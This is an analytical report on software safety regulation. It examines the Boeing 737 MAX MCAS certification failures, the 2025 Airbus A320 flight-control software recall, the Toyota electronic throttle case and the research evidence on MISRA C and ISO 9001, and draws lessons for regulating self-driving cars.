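The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) is the most detailed account of the approval. The FAA set up the review, with Christopher Hart as independent chairman. Its 28 members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

Boeing classed an MCAS failure as "hazardous", one step below catastrophic, which means a target of 10⁻⁷ failures per flight hour. It assumed that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight range only one-thousandth of the time (10⁻³), which left the system itself with a target of 10⁻⁴. A fleet of 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each could then have 30 failures a year and still meet the target. The reviewers said that this was not a standard approach, and that the 10⁻³ figure came from guidance for choosing flight tests. Both accidents happened soon after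 take-off, a phase that is part of every flight.

The grade also depended on pilots reacting quickly. Under FAA guidance, test pilots were to allow about one second to recognise a fault and three more to respond, and manufacturers had come to assume those four seconds in their designs. MCAS moves the stabiliser a little over one degree in four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome, and almost two and a half degrees in nine seconds.

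The reviewers found no studies that supported the four-second reaction time. The three-second part went back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Test pilots also know which fault is coming. A NASA study had found that working airline pilots reacted much more slowly, even to events they expected. Boeing also had not fully considered the other warnings that a broken angle sensor sets off, which could distract pilots from the moving stabiliser.

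Boeing's grade for a false activation mattered more for the aircraft's design than for the quality of its code. "Hazardous" corresponds to level B in DO-178C, and the extra testing and checking at level A would not have added a second sensor. But a grade of "catastrophic" would have ruled out a design that relied on one sensor, because aviation rules do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe.

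### The change that the safety assessment missed

Boeing originally designed MCAS for high speeds, but extended it after its test pilots found that the MAX behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed. The tail is less effective at these speeds, so the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. Hart said this made a relatively benign system "much more aggressive".

In the software, the change was a set of new values in a table that MCAS consulted. The reviewers could follow it through the numbered revisions of the requirements:

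| Revision | What it contained | Safety analysis the reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| C | High-speed values only | Boeing analysed the effects of failures |
| D | Low-speed values, added during flight tests | None documented |
| E | The version on the aircraft the FAA approved | None documented |

Boeing had reasons for not redoing the analysis. It had decided that high speed was the critical case, so extending MCAS to low speeds did not seem to increase the hazard. It had also concluded that several false activations were no worse than one, because the crew would return the stabiliser to its proper position each time. Its engineers did not regard MCAS as new, since a version was already flying on a military tanker based on the 767.

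The analysis of the angle sensors had a subtler gap because Boeing had studied only the worst combination, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives false readings. That combination was already rated catastrophic before MCAS existed, so adding MCAS could not worsen its rating, and Boeing did not revise the analysis. But MCAS had made false readings from a single sensor much more dangerous, and these are far more likely than two simultaneous failures.

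The law on modified aircraft also drew attention away from the sensor. Because the MAX was a version of an aircraft first approved in 1967, Boeing had to reassess only the parts it changed and the parts those changes affected. The rule did not cover parts that only affected a change, as the angle sensor affected MCAS. The reviewers recommended extending the rule to "areas affecting a change".

### Why checks on the code would not have helped

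A programmer who followed Boeing's requirements perfectly would have produced a dangerous system. An auditor tracing the low-speed values from the code would have found a requirement for them. Coding rules could have governed how the software looked up a value in the table, but not whether the value was safe. A test based on the requirements would have checked that the software moved the stabiliser when it received a steep angle, which is what it did in the accidents.

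The reviewers worked mainly from certification documents, so their findings do not rule out errors in the code. But the dangers they identified in MCAS were in its design, and would have existed even with flawless code. MCAS did not compare sensors, had no suitable limit on how far it could move the stabiliser, and relied on an untested assumption about pilots.

Traceability might still have helped if it had linked each requirement to the hazard analysis. An engineer adding low-speed values could then have discovered that the analysis covered only high speeds. Links between code and requirements alone would not have revealed this. The reviewers found that Boeing could not trace all its requirements. It also recorded assumptions, such as how pilots would respond, on "coordination sheets" outside its requirements database, with no obvious way for a design change to trigger a review of them.

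### Boeing employees working for the FAA

The FAA had authorised a unit inside Boeing to approve much of the design on its behalf, a larger arrangement than the individual designees who review software. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers, and they covered all of Boeing's airliner programmes. Some were new to the work.

The FAA at first let the unit accept about 40% of the MAX's certification plans, then delegated more as the project went on. It initially kept responsibility for the safety documents related to MCAS, but later delegated those too.

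FAA engineers knew something about MCAS, but Boeing described it in fragments across several documents, many of them updates to papers for the previous 737, and briefed different groups separately. The hazard analysis reached the FAA too late to influence the design, and only as a summary. Boeing had also removed the description of MCAS from the draft crew manual, so the FAA board that decided on pilot training did not fully understand the function either.

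The reviewers also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who were acting for the FAA. An employee with a concern had to try to settle it within Boeing's unit before involving the FAA's experts. The reviewers still thought that delegation, which most aviation authorities use, could be safe with adequate supervision. They also thought that direct FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer MCAS. This can't be checked, but it is plausible, because an FAA specialist who knew that MCAS used the stabiliser in a new way would likely have demanded a separate analysis.

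The House of Representatives' transportation committee was harsher in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). It blamed the crashes on engineers' faulty assumptions, management's lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", and accused Boeing of withholding crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots. The Democratic majority's staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

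The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that weaknesses in the FAA's guidance led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*. Even after some reforms, the auditors could not tell whether the FAA would spot the next serious problem at Boeing's unit. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations in the inspector general's report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*.

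### The 2020 law and delegation in 2026

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but put conditions on it. The FAA must now review a manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave before it can delegate approval of a critical design feature. It must also approve the individuals who act on its behalf inside the company, and managers may not interfere with their work. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. The Act also requires manufacturers to have safety management systems, meaning defined roles, processes and records for finding and controlling risk over a product's life.

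These provisions closely match the MCAS failures. For example, the rule on human behaviour would have put the four-second assumption before a government engineer. That engineer might still have accepted it, since it came from the FAA's own guidance.

The most visible change to delegation since then has been in the inspection of finished aircraft, which is separate from design approval. The FAA took over the final airworthiness checks on every new MAX in 2019, and on 787s in 2022 because of production faults. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA did the checks in alternate weeks. Their findings were similar, so in July 2026 the FAA let Boeing issue all the airworthiness certificates again (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

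Alternating weeks was a sensible experiment, and a regulator could copy it to test whether a car company's own inspectors are lenient. The experiment was limited because Boeing knew whose week it was. The inspections also checked whether workers had built each aircraft correctly, so they would have passed a MAX with MCAS working as designed, even though the design was flawed.

The FAA still approves new versions of the 737 as changes to the old design. It approved the largest, the MAX 10, on 20 October 2026 after extensive reviews and thousands of hours of test flights, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). EconoTimes' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX-10, Triggering Safety Upgrade Deadlines* (2026) reported that the approval was an amended certificate and triggered deadlines for safety upgrades to American-registered aircraft.

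### What happened to the A320

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped and it lost about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa, according to NTSB Reports (2025), a site that republishes American accident investigators' records. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation bureau BEA, says the dive lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it.

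The suspected part was one of the A320's two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move control surfaces on the wings and tail. JetBlue traced the fault to the second ELAC and replaced it, according to its report to the FAA, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*.

Accounts of the cause differ. Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need. The American investigators write that Airbus had identified a concern with the ELAC's software design as a possible contributing factor, and they don't mention radiation. According to the French notice, the dive probably happened while control was switching from one ELAC to the other. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that three passengers are suing JetBlue, Airbus and the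 computer's maker, Thales, and that their lawyers have used the French notice to cast doubt on the radiation explanation.

These explanations may fit together. Radiation could corrupt a value in one computer, the system could switch to the other, and poorly designed software could let the bad value reach the elevator in the process. But that is a guess, and investigators had not published a final cause.

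### Restoring the earlier version

The regulators acted without waiting for one. On 28 November the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency directive against ELAC software version L104. Airlines had to return each affected aircraft to the previous version, L103+, before its next flight. The only exception allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where engineers could do the work. According to EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), the fault could, in the worst case, move the elevator enough to overstress the aircraft's structure. The FAA issued its own order the same day.

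Airbus (2025) reported that by 1 December, three days into the recall, fewer than 100 of about 6,000 aircraft still needed the change. On many aircraft the fix reversed a recent update and took a few hours at most, though some older ones seemed to need new hardware, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025). Among the few airlines that had a harder time, Avianca stopped taking bookings for dates up to 8 December and JetBlue planned to cancel 20 flights on the Monday, according to ARY News' *6,000 A320 jets now modified, says Airbus*.

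Good records made this possible. Each combination of ELAC hardware and software has its own part number, so an airline could look up which aircraft had L104. In the United States, the order covered 2,007 aircraft, but only about 550 were in a configuration that might need work. Without version records, airlines would have had to inspect or ground the other 1,450 or so too. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates the labour at three hours and $255 per aircraft, or $140,250 in total. The estimate excludes parts, for which the FAA had no figures, and cancelled flights.

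The records weren't perfect. Airbus revised its instructions twice within about a day, partly to clarify which aircraft they covered. In July 2026, EASA replaced its directive with one that had clearer definitions and allowed later ELAC versions that Airbus approves, so airlines no longer had to stay on L103+.

Legal force also mattered. Because the only known event had caused minor injuries, an airline could have put off a request from Airbus until the next scheduled maintenance, but it could not ignore an order that forbade the next flight. Still, the order came 29 days after the incident, and airlines flew passengers on aircraft with L104 throughout that time. Most of the delay was spent working out what had gone wrong.

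The aftermath of the Lion Air crash shows how much depends on what regulators order. Nine days after the crash, the FAA also issued an emergency directive, but it added pilot instructions to the flight manual and left MCAS unchanged. The second crash came four months later. An immediate software fix would have been much harder than for the A320, because the MAX had no earlier version of MCAS that was known to be safe. But the FAA could have grounded the aircraft, as it did after the second crash.

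The FAA warned in its order that the fault could prevent continued safe flight and landing, which suggests that the A320 software was level A. Yet an update seems to have introduced or exposed a weakness that the previous version didn't have. Testing an update against its requirements will not reveal how it handles corrupted data unless one of them covers corrupted data. A strict process makes a bad update less likely, but operators also need a safe version to go back to.

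### Did the rules fail, or did people fail to follow them?

If the rules themselves were at fault, applying them to cars would repeat the failure. If the rules were good but Boeing and the FAA failed to follow them, cars might benefit from the same rules with better enforcement.

There is strong evidence that the MAX met many rules that were inadequate. The reviewers found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the regulations on whether the MAX could count as a version of the old 737, and the inspector general found that they had followed established processes more broadly. The four-second assumption came from official guidance. An advisory group had proposed better rules for safety assessments in 2001, but the FAA had still not adopted them, so manufacturers could use what the reviewers called "geriatric guidance". Hart warned that complying with every applicable rule does not necessarily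 make a complex aircraft safe.

There is also strong evidence that people did not follow existing rules. Boeing's own instructions required designers to remove a hazard, or protect against it in the design, before relying on pilots to deal with it, but for MCAS they relied on pilots first. Boeing had chosen to follow ARP4754A, an industry guide to developing whole aircraft systems, and told the FAA that its process met the guide's objectives. The reviewers found numerous instances where it did not, including Boeing's failure to assess MCAS as a complete function. The FAA required its delegates to work free from pressure, but some apparently didn't.

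The two explanations are harder to separate than they look, because the FAA had agreed to Boeing's version of the development process. When a regulator accepts a weak reading of a standard, the company can truthfully say it followed the approved process.

If Boeing had updated its safety assessment for the low-speed change, as it should have, engineers would have looked again at a false activation just after take-off and might have noticed how far the stabiliser could move. But if they had still assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds and fully undo each push, they could well have given the false activation the same grade and kept the single sensor. Following the process would have given Boeing a better chance of finding the problem. To be confident of finding it, someone also had to test the assumption on ordinary pilots with all the warnings going off at once, which the rules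 did not clearly require.

So far, there is little evidence that anyone broke the rules in the A320 case. The passengers' lawsuit alleges that JetBlue knew of a recurring autopilot problem across its fleet, but no investigator has reported that Airbus or Thales skipped a required step in approving L104. If neither did, then the update was unsafe even though it was properly approved, and the rules for aircraft already in service limited the damage.

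The MAX is an argument against adopting DO-178C alone for self-driving cars, because MCAS went wrong in the safety requirements, which developers following the standard take as given. To prevent a similar failure, a car regulator would have to require companies to redo the hazard analysis whenever a change gives the software more control over the car, and would need its own engineers who could understand the result. Before launch, a company could measure its equivalent of the four-second assumption, which might be how quickly a remote assistant responds to a stopped robotaxi, or how the driver behind a robotaxi reacts when it brakes without warning.

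## Toyota's throttle software and the evidence on coding rules

MCAS would have been dangerous even with flawless code. The car industry's best-known dispute about code itself concerns Toyota's electronic throttle, which some drivers blamed when their cars sped up without warning. NASA engineers searched the software for a cause and found none. Two experts later told an Oklahoma jury that the software was badly written, and one of them said it had probably caused a fatal crash. The jury found against Toyota. Part of the criticism was that the code broke MISRA C rules tens of thousands of times. That matters only if breaking those rules is linked to real faults, and the research supports MISRA C less than its wide use would suggest.

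### The complaints and NASA's search

In older cars, a mechanical linkage connects the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. In the 2002 Camry, Toyota replaced the linkage with sensors on the pedal, a computer that works out how far the throttle should open, and a motor that moves it.

NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) shows that complaints of unintended acceleration were rare. NHTSA received 426,911 complaints about all makes of car between 2000 and 2010. Reviewers classed 9,698 of them as unintended acceleration, including 3,054 about Toyotas. That is roughly one report a year for every 100,000 vehicles. Reports did not rise consistently as Toyota switched its models to electronic throttles, but they rose after publicity. This counts against electronics as the main cause, but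 it can't rule out a rare software fault, because a few genuine cases would go unnoticed among reports from drivers who had pressed the wrong pedal.

The U.S. Department of Transportation recognised two mechanical causes, pedals that stuck and pedals that became trapped. In 2010, NHTSA asked NASA to look for an electronic one. The NASA team had Toyota's source code and six cars bought from people who had complained. It considered two ways the throttle could open wide without leaving an error code. Two faults in the pedal sensors could together imitate a real press, or the software in the main processor could open the throttle by mistake while otherwise running the engine normally.

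The engineers found a partial short circuit in one pedal, caused by a "tin whisker", a hair of metal that had grown between two contacts. But a large acceleration would have needed a specific second fault as well, and warranty records showed no sign of a pattern. The engineers also examined more than 280,000 lines of code with several automated tools and found no defect that would open the throttle by itself.

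NASA's engineers wrote that the lack of proof that Toyota's electronic throttle had caused unintended acceleration "does not mean it could not occur". The transport secretary, Ray LaHood, overstated their finding. IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* quotes him as saying, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas. Period."

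### What the code looked like

NASA's main worry about the code's structure was its use of global variables, stored values that any part of a program can change. The Camry's computer ran about two dozen tasks that took turns on one processor, and urgent tasks could interrupt slower ones. Suppose a slow task reads a shared value of 20 and starts to add 1. An urgent task interrupts and changes the value to 5. The slow task then finishes and stores 21, overwriting the 5. Programmers can prevent this by briefly blocking interruptions, and Toyota's own coding rules required it in such cases.

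In an appendix on the software, NASA counted 11,528 shared global variables that the program could change. It found that tasks of different priority used some of them without the required protection. Toyota said its engineers had checked every shared variable by hand. NASA estimated that a thorough check would take 17 to 34 weeks.

The code also used recursion, in which a function calls itself, directly or through other functions. Each unfinished call uses part of a memory area called the stack, which in this computer had 4,096 bytes. If the stack overflows, it overwrites adjacent memory. Toyota's tool, which could not account for recursion, had predicted a maximum of 1,688 bytes, so Toyota allowed more than double that. NASA's engineers traced one of three recursive sections and did not get to the other two.

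They also saw signs of competent work. One commercial tool gave 0.74 warnings per thousand lines of code, including comment lines, and NASA regarded a rate near or below one as a sign of a well-managed process. Another tool found a real error, a list with room for 16 bytes that the programmers had filled with 17, but the engineers confirmed that it did no harm.

NASA's review was incomplete. Toyota had no way to test the whole program automatically, and NASA tried to build one but started too late to get more than intermediate results. NASA also did not assess the standards and processes that Toyota used to control hazards. Its report is therefore mostly about the finished code, and a regulator can learn little from it about how Toyota made that code.

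### Bookout v. Toyota

In 2007, Jean Bookout was driving a 2005 Camry down an exit ramp in Oklahoma when it would not stop. Bookout pulled the parking brake, which left a 100-foot skid mark from one rear tyre and a 50-foot mark from the other, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *Toyota Electronics = Guilty In Bookout*. The car crossed the road at the bottom and hit an embankment. Bookout was badly hurt, and the passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died.

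Michael Barr, a software consultant who testified for the plaintiffs, had studied Toyota's code with a team for about 18 months. Barr, in *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the slides for the trial, blamed the death of one task, which the court record calls Task X. The explanation went like this:

1. A software bug or a stray electrical event changes a bit in the operating system's list of running tasks.
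2. The computer stops running Task X, which normally works out the throttle position from the pedal.
3. Another task keeps the throttle motor at the last position Task X requested, or at a corrupted value.
4. Most of the fail-safes don't act, because they are part of Task X.
5. The watchdog, a timer that should restart a computer when its software stops working, does not notice.

Barr thought the stack was one likely source of the corruption. The analysis behind Toyota's figure for stack use had missed about 350 functions and the operating system's own needs, and Barr put the true maximum at 94% of the stack, not counting recursion. Operating-system data lay next to the stack in memory. Barr also said that NASA had wrongly believed the processor's memory had hardware error correction, and that NASA had never received the code for a second chip that monitored the main processor.

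Vehicle tests supported part of this account. With Task X dead and cruise control set to 68 mph, one car went past 90, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds. The tests did not measure how often Task X dies. Barr acknowledged that nobody could identify the specific defect with complete certainty, partly because restarting the car erases the evidence. He concluded only that Task X's death was more likely than not the cause.

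Toyota's expert replied that the system had several layers of protection, including a check in the monitoring chip. If Task X died and the driver then pressed or released the brake, the chip would close the throttle to idle after about a fifth of a second and stall the engine about three seconds later. So Barr's account works only if Bookout's foot was already on the brake when the task died and never came fully off it. Barr answered that many people who pump their brakes don't release them fully.

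David Cummings, a software engineer who reviewed the trial record but not the code, did not find the explanation credible. Bookout had braked to leave the highway, so the throttle was probably at idle when the trouble began. A frozen throttle would have stayed at idle, so something also had to open it. Barr answered that a single corruption could both kill the task and open the throttle. Cummings thought that combination too improbable to be the likely cause. Neither man is neutral, since the plaintiffs' lawyers hired Barr and car makers have hired Cummings's company since his review.

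The physical evidence doesn't settle the matter either. Koopman (2014), by the plaintiffs' other software expert, treats the skid marks as a sign that the throttle was open while Bookout braked. But if the parking brake made the marks, they are weak evidence of which pedal her foot was on. Barr also relied on testimony that she was alert and using the brakes, and on an estimate that the car would have stopped sooner with its throttle closed.

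In October 2013, the jury found Toyota liable for a defective product and awarded $3 million in total. The District Court of Oklahoma County's *Verdict Form* for Bookout's claims shows that the jurors also found "reckless disregard" of her rights but rejected her claim of deceit. Toyota and the plaintiffs settled confidentially the next day, before the jury could decide punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Toyota Settles Acceleration Case After $3M Verdict* (2013). Toyota had won a similar case in California earlier that month.

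The verdict is often cited as proof that software caused the crash. The form did not ask the jurors to name a defect, so the verdict can't confirm the Task X explanation. The main claims stand as follows:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The code had over 11,000 shared global variables and used recursion | NASA counted the variables, and Toyota's engineers confirmed the recursion |
| If Task X dies, the car can keep accelerating | Barr's side demonstrated this in vehicle tests |
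| The stack can overflow | Barr argued this from an analysis of the code, and NASA left the question open |
| Task X died in a customer's car during normal driving | Nobody has produced a recorded case |
| Task X's death caused the Bookout crash | Barr thought it more likely than not, and Cummings disagreed |

Some of these questions were impossible to answer because the car kept no record of what its software was doing before a crash. A rule requiring such a record would have helped both sides more than most coding rules could.

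### Should NHTSA act more like the FAA?

NASA recommended that NHTSA consider the controls that other industries, including aerospace, railways and medicine, place on safety-critical functions. It did not estimate what these controls would cost or how many crashes they might prevent.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, then reviewed NHTSA's work on unintended acceleration. Their report describes an agency with a much narrower job than the FAA's. NHTSA did not consider it part of its mission to verify the technology in cars on the road, and its defect investigations were not designed to do so. The FAA, by contrast, must approve an airliner before it carries passengers. Copying aviation's controls would therefore mean giving NHTSA a new task and engineers who could do it. That might be a lot of work. In the Toyota case, NASA's team of more than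 30 specialists spent most of a year on one system and did not finish.

### What MISRA C asks of programmers

Barr found more than 80,000 violations of MISRA C in the 2005 Camry's code. Ford and Rover had each developed rules for the C language in the 1990s, and MISRA merged them into a standard in 1998. The second edition, from 2004, has 141 rules. Three examples, in paraphrase, show the kind of mistake it targets:

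- **Don't assign a value inside a true-or-false test.** In C, two equals signs compare values and one equals sign changes a value. A programmer who means "if the brake is on" but leaves out a sign has written "switch the brake on, then carry on as if it was on all along". The compiler may accept this.
- **Don't use recursion.** Without it, a tool can calculate the most stack a program will ever need. Toyota's code broke this rule.
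- **Don't ignore error codes.** If a function reports that it failed, the program must check. According to Barr, Toyota's watchdog software discarded most of the operating system's error codes.

Two of these rules are directly relevant to Barr's theory, but the total of 80,000 violations is much less informative. NASA checked 35 of the rules and found that Toyota's code broke 14 of them just over 7,100 times. Nearly 99% of those violations involved three rules about macros, which are abbreviations that the compiler expands before it translates the code. NASA's tool could check mainly rules of that kind, so the violations it could not detect may be more serious. As in German's study of avionics code, a total can mix dangerous defects with matters of style.

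Toyota had its own coding rules, which were older than MISRA C. It told NASA that it followed about half of the MISRA rules. Barr found only 11 MISRA rules in Toyota's standard and said the code broke five of them, along with at least 32% of Toyota's rules overall. This seems more damaging than the 80,000 MISRA violations, because a company that doesn't enforce the rules it chose for itself may not enforce much else.

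Global variables caused a similar argument. Philip Koopman, who had not seen the code, told the jury that the academic standard was zero and that 10,000 was not safe. Cummings (2017), in *Why every embedded software developer should care about the Toyota verdict*, counted 68 global variables in an 8,552-line program published by Koopman's own research group. At that rate, a million lines, the size the jury heard for Toyota's code, would contain nearly 8,000. This is a good point against zero as a standard. But by NASA's figures, the 2005 Camry had about 564,000 lines of code, including comments, so Toyota had around 20 global variables per thousand lines, compared with eight in the university research program, which did not control a throttle.

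### Do violations point to real faults?

Boogerd and Moonen (2008), in *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards*, tested MISRA C against the history of the driver software for a small card that let phones receive television. The software had about 91,000 lines of C, and the researchers had 214 versions of it. Its programmers had not used a coding standard, so they had not already removed the violations.

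The study followed each violation from version to version and counted it as a hit if programmers later changed or deleted the line containing it to fix a fault. About 17% of all lines were part of a fix at some point, so choosing lines at random would produce a hit about that often.

The code broke 72 of the 141 rules. For nine of them, the researchers reported a hit rate significantly better than chance. For 29, no violation was on a line that needed fixing, although some of those rules had been broken only once or twice. When the researchers grouped the rules by how violations and faults rose and fell together, the three groups had hit rates of 3%, 4% and 7%. Overall, a line that broke a MISRA rule was less likely than a random line to need fixing.

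Even the nine successes are weaker than they look. In the full results, four of those rules had only two violations each, with one hit apiece. Two random guesses would produce at least one hit 31% of the time, so those four results mean very little. The other five rules had between 36 and 258 violations and hit rates of 24 to 28%. The clearest success was a rule against statements that have no effect, which are often a sign that the programmer intended something else.

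Boogerd and Moonen repeated the work on a larger program for television sets, over about 40 releases, in *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults* (2009). This time ten rules predicted where faults would be. In the files that programmers had worked on, between 10% and 40% of the violations of those rules were hits. Three of the ten concern conversions between types of number, which can change a value without warning. For example, storing 300 in a variable that holds only 0 to 255 typically leaves 44. The product's software architect had already suspected that those rules were linked to known faults.

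The two studies had little else in common, even though both products came from the same company. The second paper counts one rule that did well in both, while the published tables suggest two. A regulator would therefore struggle to choose a short list of rules that works for every car maker.

Most of the violations in the second study were trivial. The paper attributes 83% of them to a single rule, though its results table implies roughly 70%. The rule forbids a newer way of marking comments, which are notes for programmers that the computer ignores.

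The method probably underestimates the value of MISRA C somewhat, because neither a fix that only adds a missing line nor a violation that marks an undiscovered fault counts in the rules' favor. The priorities for a television card also differ from those for a brake controller, and the studies don't separate dangerous faults from annoying ones. They can't show what would have happened if the programmers had followed the rules from the start.

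### How fixing harmless code can add faults

Les Hatton, a computer scientist, had already argued that strict compliance with coding rules could make software worse. Every change to a program risks introducing a new mistake. In a 1984 study of IBM software, Edward Adams put the risk at about 15% for each correction. If most violations are harmless, programmers who fix every one take that risk many times for no benefit.

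Hatton (2005), in *Language subsetting in an industrial context*, put this into a formula. Let *f* be the number of real faults that the rules detect, *g* the number of false alarms, and *p* the chance that a change introduces a new fault. Correcting everything removes the *f* faults but adds *p*(*f* + *g*) new ones, so the software gets worse if:

*p*(*f* + *g*) > *f*

Hatton checked seven commercial programs, about 135,000 lines in total, against the 2004 edition and estimated at least 35 false alarms for each real fault. A thousand lines of code typically contain eight real faults, which at that ratio would come with 280 false alarms. If each correction had a 15% chance of introducing a new fault, acting on all 288 warnings would remove eight faults and create about 43. That chance would have to be below 3% for the corrections to break even.

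The formula is sound, but 15% is probably much too high here. Adams studied corrections of real faults in complicated software, and changing comment markers or adding a pair of brackets is far safer. Nobody seems to have measured the risk of such changes, so it isn't clear whether it is above or below 3%. Hatton had also published a rival, much shorter set of rules, though that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

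Toyota's 80,000 violations sounded terrible in court because the jury had nothing to compare them with. They come to between 140 and 270 per thousand lines, depending on whether comments count as lines. Hatton's seven programs averaged nearly 290. Tools count violations differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Toyota's code was fairly ordinary by this measure.

This matters most for old code. A self-driving company that had to bring millions of existing lines into full compliance by a deadline would face the risk Hatton described. A company that starts a new program under the rules would not, because its programmers are writing the code for the first time anyway.

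### What MISRA's defenders reply

Chris Hills, a member of the group that writes MISRA C, agrees with some of this criticism. In *MISRA C Is Useful*, he complains that auditors treated "100% MISRA compliance" as a box to tick, which showed that they didn't understand the standard. Companies are supposed to use it as building blocks for their own rules. They may break a rule if they record the reason, and Hills expected that nearly every project would need to. Under the 2004 edition, a company could in theory have broken every rule and still complied, as long as it recorded its reasons. The 2012 edition made about ten rules mandatory and added a reason for every rule, so that programmers could judge when it applied.

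On this view, the studies measured the wrong thing. Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill (2019), in *The MISRA C Coding Standard*, describe the standard's purpose as "Error Prevention, Not Bug Finding". A ban on recursion, for instance, is useful mainly because it lets engineers prove that the stack is big enough, a benefit that would never appear in a list of lines that needed fixing. Hills adds that the rules have little value outside a disciplined process. One of the standard's directives is that programmers should be able to trace all code to documented requirements.

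The claim that programmers who follow the rules from the start make fewer dangerous errors is plausible, but its supporters rely on expert judgement and give no numbers. The studies by Boogerd and Moonen provide direct but limited evidence that most violations are harmless. They cover only the 2004 edition of the rules, and later editions may do better.

A law that simply required MISRA compliance would therefore be a poor idea. A better law would require a company to choose its coding rules, justify each exception and show that it enforces them. An auditor could check all three, and Toyota would apparently have failed such an audit.

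### Languages that prevent some of these errors

Many MISRA rules exist because C allows dangerous operations, such as writing past the end of a list and damaging whatever is stored next to it. Memory-safe languages, such as Rust, prevent this in ordinary code, either by rejecting the program before it runs or by stopping it when the error occurs. Rust also rejects most programs in which two tasks could change the same value at once without protection. NASA had this concern about Toyota's global variables.

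The case for memory-safe languages comes largely from security. Attackers can use memory errors to take over phones and web browsers, so the companies that make those products count such errors carefully. An error that lets an attacker overwrite a car's throttle command could also overwrite it by accident. But an attacker can deliberately create the rare conditions that trigger an error, while an accident needs them to arise by chance, so cutting security flaws by 90% would not necessarily cut car crashes by nearly as much.

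A memory-safe language such as Rust might have prevented some, but not all, of the faults Barr listed in the Camry. It would have blocked many of the ways one part of the program could corrupt another's memory. It would not have corrected a bit flipped by radiation, moved the fail-safes out of Task X or made the watchdog check every task. A memory-safe program may also stop when it detects an error. A phone can then restart the app, but a car at 70 mph needs something else to bring it safely to a halt.

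## ISO 9001 certificates and paid auditors in other industries

Toyota would apparently have failed an audit of its coding rules if the auditor had looked carefully and reported what they found. Auditors don't always do that, particularly when the company they are checking pays them. There is little research on this in car software, but economists and management researchers have studied certificates and outside auditors in other industries. The best evidence on auditors comes from a randomised experiment with factories in India. There is more research on ISO 9001, the general quality-management certificate, but it mostly measures financial results.

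### ISO 9001 and company performance

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among surviving companies, adopters had faster growth in sales, employment and average pay. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

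These outcomes don't include product failures, and a company that makes unreliable brake sensors can grow quickly before a recall. Matching also doesn't remove every difference between the groups, because a well-run company with plans to expand may be more likely to seek a certificate. And a certificate can bring in sales without any change to the product, because some large customers buy only from certified suppliers.

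Most later research has also looked at financial performance. *Recovering a lost ISO 9001 certification* (Cândido, Serra Coelho and Peixinho, 2026) lists studies from 2015 to 2025, most of which found that certified companies did better financially. But its own study of 101 Portuguese companies that regained the certificate after a full year without it found that their profitability and sales growth over the next three years did not differ significantly from those of similar companies. The companies may have kept their good habits during the gap, or the certificate may never have made much difference.

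The research that Cândido and colleagues review also suggests that companies that adopt ISO 9001 to improve their own work tend to benefit more than those that adopt it because customers demand it. This weakens the case for a legal requirement, because any self-driving company that wants the certificate for its own reasons can already get one, so a law would mainly add companies that don't want it.

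### Defects, customer satisfaction and audit findings

*The Influence of ISO 9000 Certification on Process Compliance* (Gray, Anand and Roth, 2015), a study of medical-device factories, describes process compliance as arguably the certificate's most direct target. A count of faulty goods would be more useful to a car regulator than a measure of compliance.

*ISO 9000 Impact on Product Quality in a Defense Procurement Environment* (Blessner, Mazzuchi and Sarkani, 2012) found that most earlier studies had relied on surveys and interviews about whether quality had improved. It instead examined 46,541 deliveries from 791 suppliers to an American military shipbuilder. The shipbuilder's inspectors rejected 6.0% of deliveries from suppliers whose quality systems met ISO 9001, compared with 4.0% from the others. Some of those rejections were for faulty paperwork. The rates for physical defects alone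 were 2.2% and 1.5%.

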